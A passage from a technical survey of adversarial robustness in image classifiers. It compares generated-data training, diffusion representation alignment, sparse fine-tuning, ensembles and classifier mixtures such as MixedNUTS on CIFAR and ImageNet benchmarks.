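Wang, Pang and colleagues kept the recipe almost unchanged but replaced DDPM with EDM, a newer diffusion model that needs only about 20 denoising steps per image. They generated images by class, so each image came with its label. For the set of one million, they generated five million images and kept the 20% of each class that a standard classifier scored highest. Generated images made up about 70% of each batch, or 80% for larger sets. They trained using TRADES with $\beta = 5$ and weight averaging.

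An earlier WideResNet-28-10 trained on a million DDPM images for 800 epochs had 87.33% clean accuracy and 60.73% accuracy under AutoAttack. Training on a million EDM images for the same number of epochs gave 91.43% and 63.96%. Part of the improvement came from specifying the class when generating the images. In a 400-epoch test, EDM images generated with a specified class gave 91.12% and 63.35%, compared with 89.76% and 62.45% for those generated without one.

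The next table gives their WideResNet-28-10 results on CIFAR-10.

| Generated images | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 84.41% | 54.57% |
| None | 800 | 83.60% | 53.13% |
| 1 million | 400 | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| 1 million | 800 | 91.43% | 63.96% |
| 20 million | 400 | 91.27% | 63.69% |
| 20 million | 800 | 92.08% | 65.66% |
| 20 million | 2,400 | 92.44% | 67.31% |

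The first million images bring most of the gain in clean accuracy. Going from one million to 20 million does very little at 400 epochs, and most of the further improvement comes from training six times as long. Longer training without generated images lowers both accuracies. (The rows also differ in batch size, which was smaller for the runs with one million images.)

How often the network trains on each image explains the pattern. An epoch always contains 50,000 images, regardless of how many are available. With one million generated images, the network trains on each about 14 times in 400 epochs. With 20 million, it draws only 16 million in the same 400 epochs, so some are never used. Over 2,400 epochs, each is used about five times. The larger set helps because it lets training continue without overfitting, so the difference between 91.12% and 92.44% reflects both more data and more compute.

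Random variation between runs is a minor concern. In five runs with one million images and 400 epochs, clean accuracy varied by ±0.15 points and accuracy under AutoAttack by ±0.12 points.

The recipe also raises clean and robust accuracy on other datasets, but the size of the gain depends on the generator's training data. On Tiny-ImageNet, a WideResNet-28-10 trained without generated images had 51.56% clean accuracy and 21.56% under AutoAttack. Adding a million images from an EDM trained only on Tiny-ImageNet raised these to 53.62% and 23.40%. With a million images from an EDM trained on all of ImageNet, they were 65.19% and 31.30%. Most of the larger gain comes from the photographs outside Tiny-ImageNet that were used to train the generator.

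### Aligning a classifier with a diffusion model

Huang, Chen and Lin also used the diffusion model in diffusion representation alignment (DRA), which trains the classifier to reproduce the diffusion model's internal description of a picture, even under attack. The diffusion model has to form this description of what the picture shows in order to remove noise from it.

At each training step, the method adds a little noise to the clean image $x$ and passes it through the frozen diffusion model. On CIFAR, the target $d(x)$ is the signal at the narrowest part of that network, averaged over all positions in the image. The classifier receives the attacked image $x'$ and produces its own features $h(x')$ just before the final layer. A small three-layer network $g$ translates these features into the format of the diffusion model, and training minimises

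$$L_{\mathrm{AT}} - \lambda \cos\left(g(h(x')),\, d(x)\right)$$

where $L_{\mathrm{AT}}$ is the usual robust loss (TRADES in these experiments) and $\lambda$ is 1.2. The cosine is 1 when the two descriptions point in the same direction. After training, the user discards $g$ and the diffusion model, so classifying an image takes no longer than before. Because the diffusion model is frozen, the alignment term cannot pull the target towards attacked features, the problem that Waseda and colleagues addressed with stop-gradient.

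| Training data | Network | Clean accuracy, without → with DRA | AutoAttack, without → with DRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.62% → 89.18% | 55.27% → 57.71% |
| CIFAR-10 and 1 million generated | WideResNet-28-10 | 91.12% → 92.32% | 63.35% → 64.09% |
| CIFAR-10 and 20 million generated | WideResNet-28-10 | 92.44% → 93.17% | 67.31% → 67.86% |
| CIFAR-10 and 50 million generated | ViT-B/2 | 94.35% → 95.13% | 71.31% → 72.03% |
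| CIFAR-100 and 1 million generated | WideResNet-28-10 | 68.34% → 69.85% | 35.72% → 36.27% |
| ImageNet and 4 million generated | ConvNeXt-B | 74.40% → 76.30% | 54.34% → 56.42% |
| ImageNet and 4 million generated | ViT-B/16 | 74.67% → 76.86% | 54.88% → 55.53% |

Both accuracies rise in every row. The results with DRA are averages of three runs, while most of the CIFAR baselines come from earlier papers or released networks, but the gains are several times the run-to-run variation that Wang, Pang and colleagues measured for this recipe. Accuracy also improves under the Euclidean attack, which training did not include. With 20 million images it rises from 70.25% to 71.77%, whereas the IKL loss lowered it.

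A lower $\beta$ could not have produced the second row. With one million generated images, Wang, Pang and colleagues' network had 91.83% clean and 63.03% robust accuracy at $\beta = 3$. Lowering $\beta$ to 2 raised clean accuracy to 92.46% and reduced robust accuracy to 62.32%. Linear interpolation between these results gives about 62.5% robust accuracy at DRA's clean accuracy, while DRA reaches 64.09%.

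The largest gain in clean accuracy, 4.6 points, occurs without generated images. It also involves no outside data, because the diffusion model was trained on the same CIFAR-10 images. The gain shrinks to 1.2 points with a million generated images and 0.7 with 20 million, so the benefits of the two uses of the diffusion model partly overlap. However, they affect the network differently. Huang, Chen and Lin counted the directions in the classifier's feature space needed to keep 99% of its clean accuracy. A network trained on CIFAR-10 alone needed 14. Generated images lowered the number to 11, while DRA raised it to 42, which suggests that DRA produces more varied features.

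Alignment helped or hurt robustness depending on the target. Huang, Chen and Lin trained the same encoder design that the diffusion model uses to classify noisy images instead of removing the noise. A simple classifier on top of its features was about as accurate as one on the diffusion features. But aligning to this encoder gave 62.62% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 64.09% when aligning to the diffusion model and 63.35% without alignment. Training on noisy images is therefore not enough, and learning to remove the noise seems to matter.

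On ImageNet they also tried features from three pretrained encoders (DINOv3, MAE and CLIP), but training collapsed within a few epochs each time, even with $\lambda$ as low as 0.1. Stable Diffusion 1.5, a public image generator not adapted to CIFAR-10, did work as a target, though less well than the EDM trained on CIFAR-10. It gave 91.59% clean and 63.60% robust accuracy.

Another option is to turn the diffusion model's encoder into the classifier and train it adversarially. On CIFAR-10 alone, this gave 87.77% clean accuracy and 55.76% robust accuracy, both lower than DRA's, and each epoch took 1.35 times as long.

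### Starting from pretrained networks

DINOv3, a family of image networks trained on a very large collection of unlabeled photographs, works well as a starting point for adversarial training, although it failed as a target. After adversarial training on ImageNet, a ViT-B/16 that started from DINOv3 weights has 74.67% clean accuracy and 54.88% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% and 48.06% for the same architecture trained from scratch. If the two runs otherwise had the same data and length, pretraining adds 4.0 percentage points of clean accuracy and 6.8 of robust accuracy.

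DRA raises the clean accuracy of the network trained from scratch to 73.77% and its robust accuracy to 50.24%. This closes three quarters of the gap to the pretrained network in clean accuracy but only a third of the gap in robustness.

Pretraining can also be adversarial. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a network adversarially on ImageNet before adapting it to CIFAR-10, and Carmon and colleagues compare their own network with it. The pretrained network has 87.1% clean accuracy and 57.4% accuracy under PGD, while the original method of Mądry and colleagues has 87.3% and 45.8%. Clean accuracy barely changes, and the gain in robust accuracy is smaller than it looks, since a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts lowered the pretrained network's 57.4% to 52.9% on a tenth of the test set.

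Large pretrained networks take a lot of memory to train, so some researchers update only a small part of them. The most common technique, LoRA, freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to each weight matrix, stored as the product of two narrow matrices. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, October 2026) proposed changing a few of the original weights instead.

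Their method, SAFT, first runs one epoch of adversarial training and adds up the size of each weight's gradient. In a transformer pretrained on ImageNet, 5% of the weights accounted for 67.7% of the total. SAFT then goes back to the pretrained network and trains only the top 5% of the weights in its main layers. This gave 82.55% clean accuracy and 44.41% accuracy under PGD-20. Training a random 5% instead gave 52.32% and 11.92%, and training the 5% with the largest gradients on clean images gave 54.33% and 25.36%.

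| ViT-B on CIFAR-10 | Weights trained | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, plain adversarial training | 85.2 million | 85.04% | 41.16% |
| LoRA, plain adversarial training | 4.7 million | 79.51% | 38.63% |
| SAFT, plain adversarial training | 3.1 million | 82.55% | 41.61% |
| All weights, TRADES | 85.2 million | 86.24% | 41.38% |
| LoRA, TRADES | 4.7 million | 86.26% | 38.00% |
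| SAFT, TRADES | 3.1 million | 87.00% | 41.04% |

SAFT has higher clean and robust accuracy than LoRA with either loss function. Compared with full training under the plain loss, SAFT's clean accuracy is 2.5 points lower and its robust accuracy is 0.45 points higher. Under TRADES, its clean accuracy is 0.8 points higher and its robust accuracy is 0.3 points lower. On two other pretrained transformers, full training is clearly better than SAFT on both measures. Wang, Ding and Wang acknowledge that SAFT does not eliminate the trade-off and that its clean accuracy is usually lower than that of full training.

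Its main benefit is a modest saving in memory. Peak use fell from 6.55 to 5.58 gigabytes, while a training step took as long as before. All these networks are also weak by current standards. A plain WideResNet-28-10 trained from scratch reached 87.49% and 50.96% in the RAAT experiments, so ordinary ImageNet pretraining followed by 40 epochs of adversarial training is not a quick way to get a good robust classifier.

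Image-text models such as CLIP are a harder case. CLIP learned to match pictures with their captions, and it classifies a picture by comparing it with a short text for each class, so it can handle classes it wasn't trained to recognise. Robust fine-tuning on one dataset could damage this ability, so a fair test has to measure clean and robust accuracy on other datasets too. AdvLoRA applies low-rank updates to such models, but these updates may work less well on harder tasks. In Wang, Ding and Wang's results for an image-only transformer on Tiny-ImageNet, LoRA had 55.53% clean accuracy but only 4.89% under AutoAttack, compared with 58.82% and 14.92% for full training.

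### Cost

Generating the images used to take a lot of compute. Ouyang, Xie and Cheng (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through the Contrastive-Guided Diffusion Process*, put the time needed to generate 100 million DDPM images at more than 99 GPU-days. EDM needs far fewer steps per image, and Wang, Pang and colleagues have released their images, so others can train on CIFAR without generating any.

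The main remaining drawback is training time. Huang, Chen and Lin's CIFAR runs took about two minutes per epoch on four H100 GPUs. At that speed, 400 epochs take 13 hours and 2,400 epochs take 80 hours, or 320 GPU-hours per classifier. For a WideResNet-28-10, the longer run and the larger image set together raise clean accuracy by 1.3 points and robust accuracy by 4.0 points. DRA adds 4% to training time on CIFAR and 13% on ImageNet, so it needs much less extra training time for each point of clean accuracy gained.

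### A smaller gap in clean accuracy

Extra data has greatly improved the combinations of clean accuracy and robustness that classifiers can reach, but the trade-off is gone only if robust classifiers match the clean accuracy of standard classifiers trained on the same images.

Raghunathan and colleagues' standard WideResNet-28-10 had 95.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Robust versions of this architecture are about 11 points behind without generated images, 4.1 points behind with one million, and 2.8 points behind with 20 million. DRA reduces the 2.8-point gap to 2.0. But the standard network was trained without generated images, and adding half a million unlabelled photographs raised its clean accuracy to 96.4%. If generated images helped it as much as the photographs did, the gap would be about a point wider. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues mention a common belief that generated images do not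 improve standard classifiers, but that belief predates EDM.

Varying the TRADES weight $\beta$ is a more direct test. With one million generated images, lowering $\beta$ from 5 to 2 raised the WideResNet's clean accuracy by 1.3 points and cut its accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.0. In the original TRADES experiments, which used a smaller network and no extra images, the same change raised clean accuracy by 3.5 points and cut accuracy under PGD-20 by 2.4. In both cases, the network lost about 0.7 to 0.8 points of robust accuracy for each clean point gained. For this network, then, the extra data shifted the trade-off frontier but left its slope nearly unchanged. The ViT-B/2 trained on 50 million images lost no robustness from the same change, perhaps because it still had room to improve on clean images before clean accuracy and robustness came into conflict.

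Ouyang and colleagues' analysis gives one reason why clean and robust accuracy could still conflict with any amount of data. They consider two classes with normally distributed features, centred on $\mu$ and $-\mu$, and ask which generated data would best train a linear classifier. The generated classes should lie along $\mu$ for clean accuracy and along $\mu - \varepsilon\mathbf{1}$, which subtracts the attacker's budget from every feature, for robust accuracy. With two features of strength 1.0 and 0.3 and a budget of 0.2, these directions are (1.0, 0.3) and (0.8, 0.1). The robust classifier should rely much less on the weak feature, and more data will not change that. The two directions coincide only when all features are equally strong.

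The conflict also depends on which changes the attacker can make. Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks to withstand rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with small shifts. Even without extra data, this raised clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0% and accuracy under the worst rotation and shift from 0.2% to 73.9%. Adding unlabelled images raised these figures to 95.8% and 75.1%. They also used unlabelled images to train a network to withstand small changes to colour values. It was more accurate on clean images than a standard network at every size of labelled training set they tried. The standard network was trained without the unlabelled images, so some of its rival's advantage may come from the extra data.

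## Experiments with ensembles and mixtures of classifiers

The methods described so far train one network to handle both clean and attacked images. Researchers have also combined several classifiers, hoping that one will be right where another is wrong. A diversity-trained ensemble averages the predictions of networks trained to make different mistakes. A model soup averages the weights of separately tuned networks. A mixture averages the predictions of two classifiers, one standard and one robust. Most of the evidence on clean accuracy concerns mixtures.

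### Networks trained to make different mistakes

An attack built for one network often fools another, because networks trained on the same images tend to learn the same fragile cues. If the members of an ensemble relied on different cues, an attack on one member would leave the others correct, and usually the ensemble's averaged prediction too. Such an ensemble could also keep high clean accuracy, since its members can still use fragile cues.

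The methods differ in how they enforce this diversity. ADP (2019) encourages the members to spread their probabilities differently over the wrong classes. GAL compares the directions in which the members' losses rise fastest and penalises similar ones. TRS (2021) penalises every pair of members for shared directions and large gradients.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, isolated the fragile cues themselves. Their method takes a picture $x$, say of a cat, and a second picture $x_s$, say of a dog. It then searches for a slightly altered dog picture that produces nearly the same signal inside member $i$ as the cat does:

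$$x' = \arg\min_z \|f_i(z) - f_i(x)\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|z - x_s\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Here $f_i$ is the output of one hidden layer. $x'$ still looks like a dog to a person, but member $i$ is likely to classify it as a cat. DVERGE trains the other members to label $x'$ "dog", so they learn not to rely on the cues that caused member $i$'s error.

In a DVERGE ensemble of three small networks, only 3–6% of the attacks that fooled one member also fooled another, compared with 60–70% for ADP. This helps against an attacker who cannot see the ensemble, but DVERGE alone offers little protection against one who can see it and runs PGD on the averaged prediction.

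Yang and colleagues therefore combined DVERGE with adversarial training. Compared with an ensemble of five networks that used adversarial training alone, the combination had higher clean accuracy and resisted transferred attacks better, but it was less robust to direct attacks with larger perturbations. Their explanation is that networks have limited capacity, so learning more fragile cues leaves less room for robust ones. The combination seems to gain clean accuracy by giving up some robustness to direct attacks.

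Deng and Mu (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*, tested several of these methods with AutoAttack at 8/255. Each ensemble had eight ResNet-20 networks, and the results are averages over five runs. Their own method, iGAT, continues training an existing ensemble.

| Ensemble, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, average of members | AutoAttack, average of members | AutoAttack, most confident member |
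|---|---|---|---|
| TRS | 83.15% | 9.10% | 7.66% |
| ADP | 82.14% | 35.53% | 27.72% |
| GAL | 80.85% | 36.76% | 9.26% |
| DVERGE | 85.12% | 39.20% | 35.15% |
| ADP with iGAT | 84.96% | 40.36% | 29.83% |
| DVERGE with iGAT | 85.48% | 39.48% | 35.71% |

The comparison lacks a plain adversarially trained ensemble, so it cannot measure how much diversity training adds. The DVERGE ensemble probably had some adversarial training, because DVERGE alone is much weaker against direct attacks. In the RAAT experiments, a single 18-layer ResNet with plain adversarial training had higher robust accuracy (46.74% under AutoAttack) than any ensemble in the table. That ResNet is about five times as large as eight ResNet-20s together, which makes the comparison unfair to the ensembles, but the results give no evidence that diversity can replace a larger network.

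The last column scores each class by the highest probability that any member gives it, so one confident mistake can decide the answer. For example, if seven members give "cat" 90% and the eighth gives "dog" 95%, the ensemble answers "dog" even though "cat" has the higher average.

iGAT attacks the whole ensemble and distributes the attacked images among the members. It favours members that already do relatively well on an image. With eight members, the best one receives the image about half the time and the second best about a quarter of the time. A further penalty targets the most confident wrong prediction by any member. On ADP, this adds 2.8 points of clean accuracy and 4.8 points under AutoAttack. On DVERGE it adds less than half a point to each.

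Deng and Mu report improvements of up to 17%, a relative figure that corresponds to an increase in the ADP ensemble's accuracy from 39.63% to 46.27% under PGD-20. Assigning the attacked images to random members, instead of using iGAT's distribution rule, still raised its accuracy under PGD to 42.60%, so almost half the gain came from other parts of iGAT. On CIFAR-100, the gains under AutoAttack were at most 1.3 points, and one ensemble lost 1.2 points.

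They also proved that averaging two simple networks lowers the expected error on pairs of similar images from different classes, if each network is already reasonably accurate on them. The theorem compares the average of two networks with a single network of the same kind, so it doesn't show whether one network of twice the size would do as well.

### Averaging weights instead of predictions

Running eight networks on every image takes a lot of compute. A model soup avoids this by averaging the networks' weights, which leaves a single network to run. Unlike weight averaging within one training run, it combines networks from separate runs.

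Averaging the weights of two networks works only if the networks are closely related. Two networks can compute the same function with their internal units in a different order, and averaging would then combine unrelated units. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) point out in *MixedNUTS* that methods that combine weights generally need networks with the same architecture and the same starting weights.

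Croce and colleagues applied model soups to robust classifiers in 2023. They tuned networks against different kinds of attack, such as those that limit the change to each colour value and those that limit the Euclidean size of the whole change, and then averaged the networks' weights. Changing the proportions in the average adjusts the balance between kinds of robustness without further training. This is useful when the type of attack is uncertain, but it addresses a different trade-off from the one between clean and robust accuracy.

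### Mixing a standard and a robust classifier

A mixture can use two networks with nothing in common except their list of classes. Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, combine a standard classifier with class probabilities $g(x)$ and a robust one with class probabilities $h(x)$:

$$p(x) = (1-\alpha)\,g(x) + \alpha\,h(x)$$

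The weight $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. At 0 the mixture is the standard classifier, and at 1 it is the robust one.

An attacker can make the standard classifier give almost any answer with almost complete confidence. The mixture can nevertheless be robust, because probabilities cannot exceed 1 and the standard classifier can therefore add at most $1-\alpha$ to a wrong class. Suppose the robust classifier predicts class $y$, and under every permitted change its probability for $y$ exceeds that for any other class $i$ by at least $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$. The worst the standard classifier can do is give class $i$ a probability of 1 and class $y$ a probability of 0. The mixture's lead for $y$ over $i$ is then

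$$(1-\alpha)(g_y - g_i) + \alpha(h_y - h_i) \;\ge\; -(1-\alpha) + \alpha\cdot\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha} = 0$$

so no permitted attack can put another class ahead of $y$.

With $\alpha = 0.7$, the robust classifier needs a probability lead of $0.3/0.7$, or about 0.43. If it gives the correct class 0.80 and the runner-up 0.15 under attack, the correct class has at least $0.7 \times 0.80 = 0.56$ in the mixture. The runner-up has at most $0.7 \times 0.15 + 0.3 = 0.405$, so the prediction stays correct. If the robust classifier gives them 0.60 and 0.30, the correct class may have only 0.42 while the runner-up has 0.51, and the attack can succeed.

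When $\alpha$ is below 0.5, the guarantee never applies because the required lead is more than 1, which is impossible. The method mixes probabilities rather than raw class scores because raw scores have no upper limit, so an attacked standard classifier could outweigh any lead.

The guarantee becomes a mathematical certificate if there is a proven limit on how fast the robust classifier's probabilities can change. Let $L_i$ be the largest possible change in $h_i$ per unit of distance. The prediction is then safe within a distance of

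$$\min_{i \ne y} \frac{h_y(x) - h_i(x) - \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}{L_y + L_i}$$

If the robust classifier's top class leads every other class by 0.8 and all the limits are equal, choosing $\alpha = 0.7$ reduces the certified distance to 46% of the robust classifier's own. For ordinary adversarially trained networks, Bai and colleagues instead estimate the lead with a strong attack, which gives evidence of robustness but no certificate.

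### Confidence in right and wrong answers

The required lead, $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$, also determines when the standard classifier can correct the robust classifier's mistake on a clean image. If the standard classifier is certain of the right answer, the mixture is correct whenever the robust classifier's wrong answer leads the right one by less than $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$. Mixing therefore works well if the robust classifier has large leads when it is right under attack and small leads when it is wrong on clean images.

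Adversarially trained networks tend to have this property. Bai and colleagues measured the average gap between the two highest probabilities for a standard and a robust 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10.

| Classifier and images | Accuracy | Average lead when right | Average lead when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, clean | 95.28% | 0.982 | 0.698 |
| Standard, AutoAttack | 0.00% | None right | 0.986 |
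| Robust, clean | 83.53% | 0.854 | 0.434 |
| Robust, AutoAttack | 40.75% | 0.774 | 0.553 |

At $\alpha = 0.6$ the threshold is 0.67. The robust classifier's lead on images it classifies correctly under attack averages 0.774, with a median of 0.933, so most of these predictions stay the same after mixing. Its lead on clean images it misclassifies averages only 0.434, so a confident standard classifier can correct many of them. If the robust classifier were equally confident in right and wrong answers, correcting its mistakes on clean images would tend to reduce robustness by a comparable amount.

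In a test with a fixed $\alpha$, accuracy under PGD-20 rose from near zero to more than 30% around $\alpha = 0.5$, about two thirds of what the robust classifier reached alone. Clean accuracy fell only slowly as $\alpha$ increased further.

A second, matched comparison gives evidence that mixing improves the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Both classifiers were WideResNet-34-10 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with the TRADES code, one with $\beta = 0$ (standard training) and the other with $\beta = 6$. At similar clean accuracy, their mixtures had higher robust accuracy under PGD-20 than single TRADES networks trained with intermediate values of $\beta$. One mixture had about 89.2% clean and 53.7% robust accuracy, the same as instance adaptive adversarial training on this architecture. Another choice of $\alpha$ gave about 92.5% and 50%. The mixtures need no new training, but each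 runs two networks, while the other methods run one.

### A learned mixing weight

The best value of $\alpha$ differs from image to image. The standard classifier is usually the better choice on clean images, while the robust classifier is better on images attacked to fool the standard one. If an attack targets only the robust classifier, the standard classifier is better, because the two networks have such different weaknesses that the attack barely affects the standard one.

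Adaptive smoothing therefore adds a mixing network that chooses $\alpha$ for each image. The network is a modified 18-layer ResNet that takes the outputs of two intermediate layers from each classifier, while the classifiers' weights stay fixed. It is trained on a mixture of clean and attacked images, with a loss that rewards both correct final predictions and choosing the more suitable classifier.

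Bai and colleagues proved that an ideal choice of $\alpha$ would make the mixture correct whenever either classifier is correct. Their construction sets $\alpha$ to 0 if the standard classifier is right and to 1 otherwise. This shows what is possible in principle, but always making that choice would require already knowing when the standard classifier is wrong.

The mixing network gives an attacker another target. It resembles a detector of attacked images, and it builds on a detector design that earlier researchers defeated by attacking the detector and the classifier together. The following CIFAR-100 results show how much the outcome depends on the attacks used to train the mixing network. The robust classifier alone has an accuracy of 69.17% on clean images, 40.86% under PGD-20 and 36.98% under AutoAttack.

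| Attack used in training the mixing network | Clean accuracy | PGD-20, mixing network hidden | PGD-20, full access | AutoAttack, full access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, mixing network hidden | 83.99% | 40.04% | 30.59% | 23.54% |
| PGD, full access | 83.96% | 39.80% | 34.48% | 26.37% |
| AutoAttack's PGD variants, full access | 80.90% | 39.26% | 38.92% | 32.94% |

The first mixing network gains 14.8 points of clean accuracy and loses only 0.8 points of robust accuracy under the attack it was trained on, but it loses 13.4 robust points under AutoAttack. The network trained on the strongest attacks is a much better compromise, gaining 11.7 clean points and losing 4.0 robust points.

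On CIFAR-10 the same approach gained less. It raised clean accuracy from 84.92% to 91.51% and lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 53.09% to 42.78%. Lowering the training budget in Hou and Liu's experiment reduced robust accuracy by about 12 points for a similar gain in clean accuracy, so the learned mixture was only slightly better than that much simpler adjustment.

Stronger classifiers gave better results. The standard classifier was a 152-layer ResNet pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, and the robust one was the WideResNet-70-16 trained on generated images. On CIFAR-100, the mixture reached 85.21% accuracy on clean data, ten points higher than the robust classifier alone, and 38.72% under AutoAttack, four points lower. On CIFAR-10, it reached 95.23% on clean data, 2.0 points higher, and 68.06% under AutoAttack, 2.6 points lower.

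To test the mixing network further, Bai and colleagues added a term to AutoAttack that pushes $\alpha$ down, which shifts the mixture towards the vulnerable standard classifier. In the CIFAR-100 experiment with the best-trained mixing network, this lowered robust accuracy only from 32.94% to 32.80%. They also report an outside test by the OODRobustBench team, whose benchmark includes kinds of attack absent from training. The mixture had higher clean accuracy than its robust member and was more robust to the unfamiliar attacks. This is encouraging, but an adaptive attack by another group would test the mixing network more directly, given the history of such detectors.

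### Changing the confidences without training

In MixedNUTS, Bai and colleagues remove the mixing network and return to a fixed $\alpha$. They instead change each classifier's confidence so that the threshold better separates the robust classifier's right answers from its wrong ones.

They replace the standard classifier's probabilities with 1 for the predicted class and 0 for every other class. This makes the classifier more confident on clean images but adds little risk under attack, where its wrong predictions already have probabilities close to 1.

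The robust classifier needs a more careful change. MixedNUTS first rescales its class scores for each image to have mean 0 and variance 1. Each rescaled score $z$ then becomes

$$s\,|u|^{p}\,\mathrm{sign}(u), \qquad u = \mathrm{GELU}(z + c)$$

GELU is a smooth function that brings negative values close to zero and leaves large positive values almost unchanged. With a negative $c$, only classes with high scores remain clearly above zero. Raising the results to the power $p$ then enlarges big values and shrinks small ones.

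For CIFAR-100, the chosen values were $s = 0.612$, $c = -2.14$, $p = 3.57$ and $\alpha = 0.986$. Because $\alpha$ is close to 1, the required lead is only $0.014/0.986$, or about 0.014, but the standard classifier still has an important role because the transformation can shrink the robust classifier's lead below that. For example, if the robust classifier's two highest rescaled scores are 3.2 and 3.0 and the other 98 are below 2, the transformation makes all 100 probabilities nearly equal, with a lead of about 0.004, so the mixture predicts the standard classifier's choice. If the top two scores are 4.5 and 3.0, the lead is more than 0.99 and the mixture predicts the robust classifier's choice, whatever the standard one predicts.

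To choose $s$, $p$, $c$ and $\alpha$, Bai and colleagues attack the robust classifier once on 1,000 images and record the scores that give the smallest leads. A search then tries 512 combinations of $s$, $p$ and $c$. For each, it sets $\alpha$ so that a chosen share of the successfully defended images (98.5% on the CIFAR datasets and 99% on ImageNet) stays above the required lead. It picks the combination that leaves the fewest misclassified clean images above that lead. The attack takes about an hour on one GPU for CIFAR-100 and almost three hours for ImageNet, and the search takes less than ten seconds on a laptop.

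The table compares MixedNUTS with its robust member and, where available, with adaptive smoothing.

| Dataset and classifier | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, robust member alone | 267 million | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| CIFAR-10, adaptive smoothing | 567 million | 95.23% | 68.06% |
| CIFAR-10, MixedNUTS | 500 million | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| CIFAR-100, robust member alone | 267 million | 75.22% | 42.67% |
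| CIFAR-100, adaptive smoothing | 567 million | 85.21% | 38.72% |
| CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS | 500 million | 83.08% | 41.80% |
| ImageNet, robust member alone | 198 million | 78.92% | 59.56% |
| ImageNet, MixedNUTS | 395 million | 81.48% | 58.50% |

(On CIFAR-10, adaptive smoothing used a slightly weaker robust member.)

MixedNUTS combines a robust classifier with a standard one. On CIFAR-100, its clean accuracy is 7.86 points higher than the robust classifier's, and its robust accuracy is 0.87 points lower. This closes about half of the 16-point gap in clean accuracy between the two classifiers. The standard classifier has 91.38% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, so linear interpolation between the two would give only 21.9% robust accuracy at the mixture's clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where the gap is smaller, MixedNUTS closes a little over a third of it and loses 1.4 and 1.1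 points of robust accuracy, respectively.

The transformation accounts for much of this. On a subset of 1,000 CIFAR-100 images, MixedNUTS had 82.8% clean and 41.6% robust accuracy, compared with 77.6% and 39.9% for a mixture of the same two classifiers without the transformation. When Bai and colleagues tuned the four numbers on only 100 images, clean accuracy rose to 85.1% and robust accuracy fell to 39.5%. This is close to the result of adaptive smoothing, but MixedNUTS doesn't require training a mixing network.

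They chose the four numbers using images from the final test sets, which could inflate the results. On the CIFAR datasets, the images not used for tuning gave nearly the same accuracies. On ImageNet, the mixture scored 82.60% clean and 60.80% robust accuracy on the images used for tuning, and 81.20% and 57.93% on the rest. The lower figures are the safer estimate, although with only five test images per class, some of the difference may be chance.

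### Attacking MixedNUTS

Standard AutoAttack could easily overestimate the robustness of this design. Replacing the standard classifier's probabilities with ones and zeros removes its gradient, and transforming the robust classifier's scores makes them nearly flat in places. Both changes could cause gradient masking.

Bai and colleagues therefore built a smooth substitute for the mixture. It uses the standard classifier's original probabilities and a blend of 90% original and 10% transformed probabilities from the robust classifier. The attack follows the substitute's gradients but counts as successful only if it fools the real mixture.

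When the attack used only the robust classifier's transformed probabilities, the CIFAR-100 mixture appeared to have 42.97% robust accuracy, slightly more than its robust member alone. Square Attack then broke 12 images that the gradient-based attacks had missed. With the 90% blend as the substitute, robust accuracy fell to 41.80% and Square Attack broke no more images. A second version, which kept the real mixture's outputs but used the substitute's gradients, gave 41.91%. The RobustBench submission used this version because it works with unmodified attack code.

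By the guarantee, if 98.5% of the images that the robust member defends really stay above the required lead, the mixture should keep at least 98.5% of that member's robust accuracy, which is 42.0% on CIFAR-100 and 70.0% on CIFAR-10. Under attack, the mixture scored 41.80% and 69.71%. These are a few tenths of a point lower, so the estimated leads were slightly too optimistic. The close agreement suggests that the mixture's robustness comes from its robust member and not from masked gradients. Since Bai and colleagues designed both the defence and these attacks, an outside attempt to break the defence would add useful evidence.

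### What a second classifier costs

MixedNUTS needs little preparation, but it must run both classifiers on every image. This increases computation per image by 25% on CIFAR-10, 39% on CIFAR-100 and 101% on ImageNet, compared with running the robust classifier alone. The CIFAR pairs have about 500 million parameters.

To check whether size alone explained the mixture's gain, Bai and colleagues trained a single TRADES network on CIFAR-10 with as many parameters as a mixture of two WideResNets. It was no better than the smaller TRADES network. But they kept the original training schedule, which they acknowledge probably did not suit the larger network. This control is weak, because larger networks did improve in other experiments with better training recipes and more data.

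The comparison with single networks is also uneven because the standard members of the CIFAR mixtures learned from millions of ImageNet-21k photographs, while their robust members used CIFAR and generated images. Some of the gain in clean accuracy therefore comes from the ImageNet photographs. This is still a practical advantage, since a user can add a pretrained standard classifier without repeating any adversarial training. The earlier mixture of two TRADES networks is better evidence for mixing itself, because both networks had the same training images.

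The mixture uses the same setting for clean and attacked images, so the user does not need to know which kind to expect, as they would with a network that has an attack-strength setting. The user can still change the balance between clean and robust accuracy by repeating the ten-second search. Distilling the two classifiers into a single network would avoid running both on every image, but it would require further training, which the mixture avoids.

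On CIFAR-10, a newer single network, the ViT-B/2 that Wu and colleagues trained with $\beta = 2$, matches the clean accuracy of MixedNUTS to within two test images. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 1.5 points higher, and it has less than a fifth of the parameters. On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS still has 5.2 points higher clean accuracy than ViT-B/2, but its robust accuracy is 0.9 points lower.

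## Repeated attacks on published methods, and the public leaderboard

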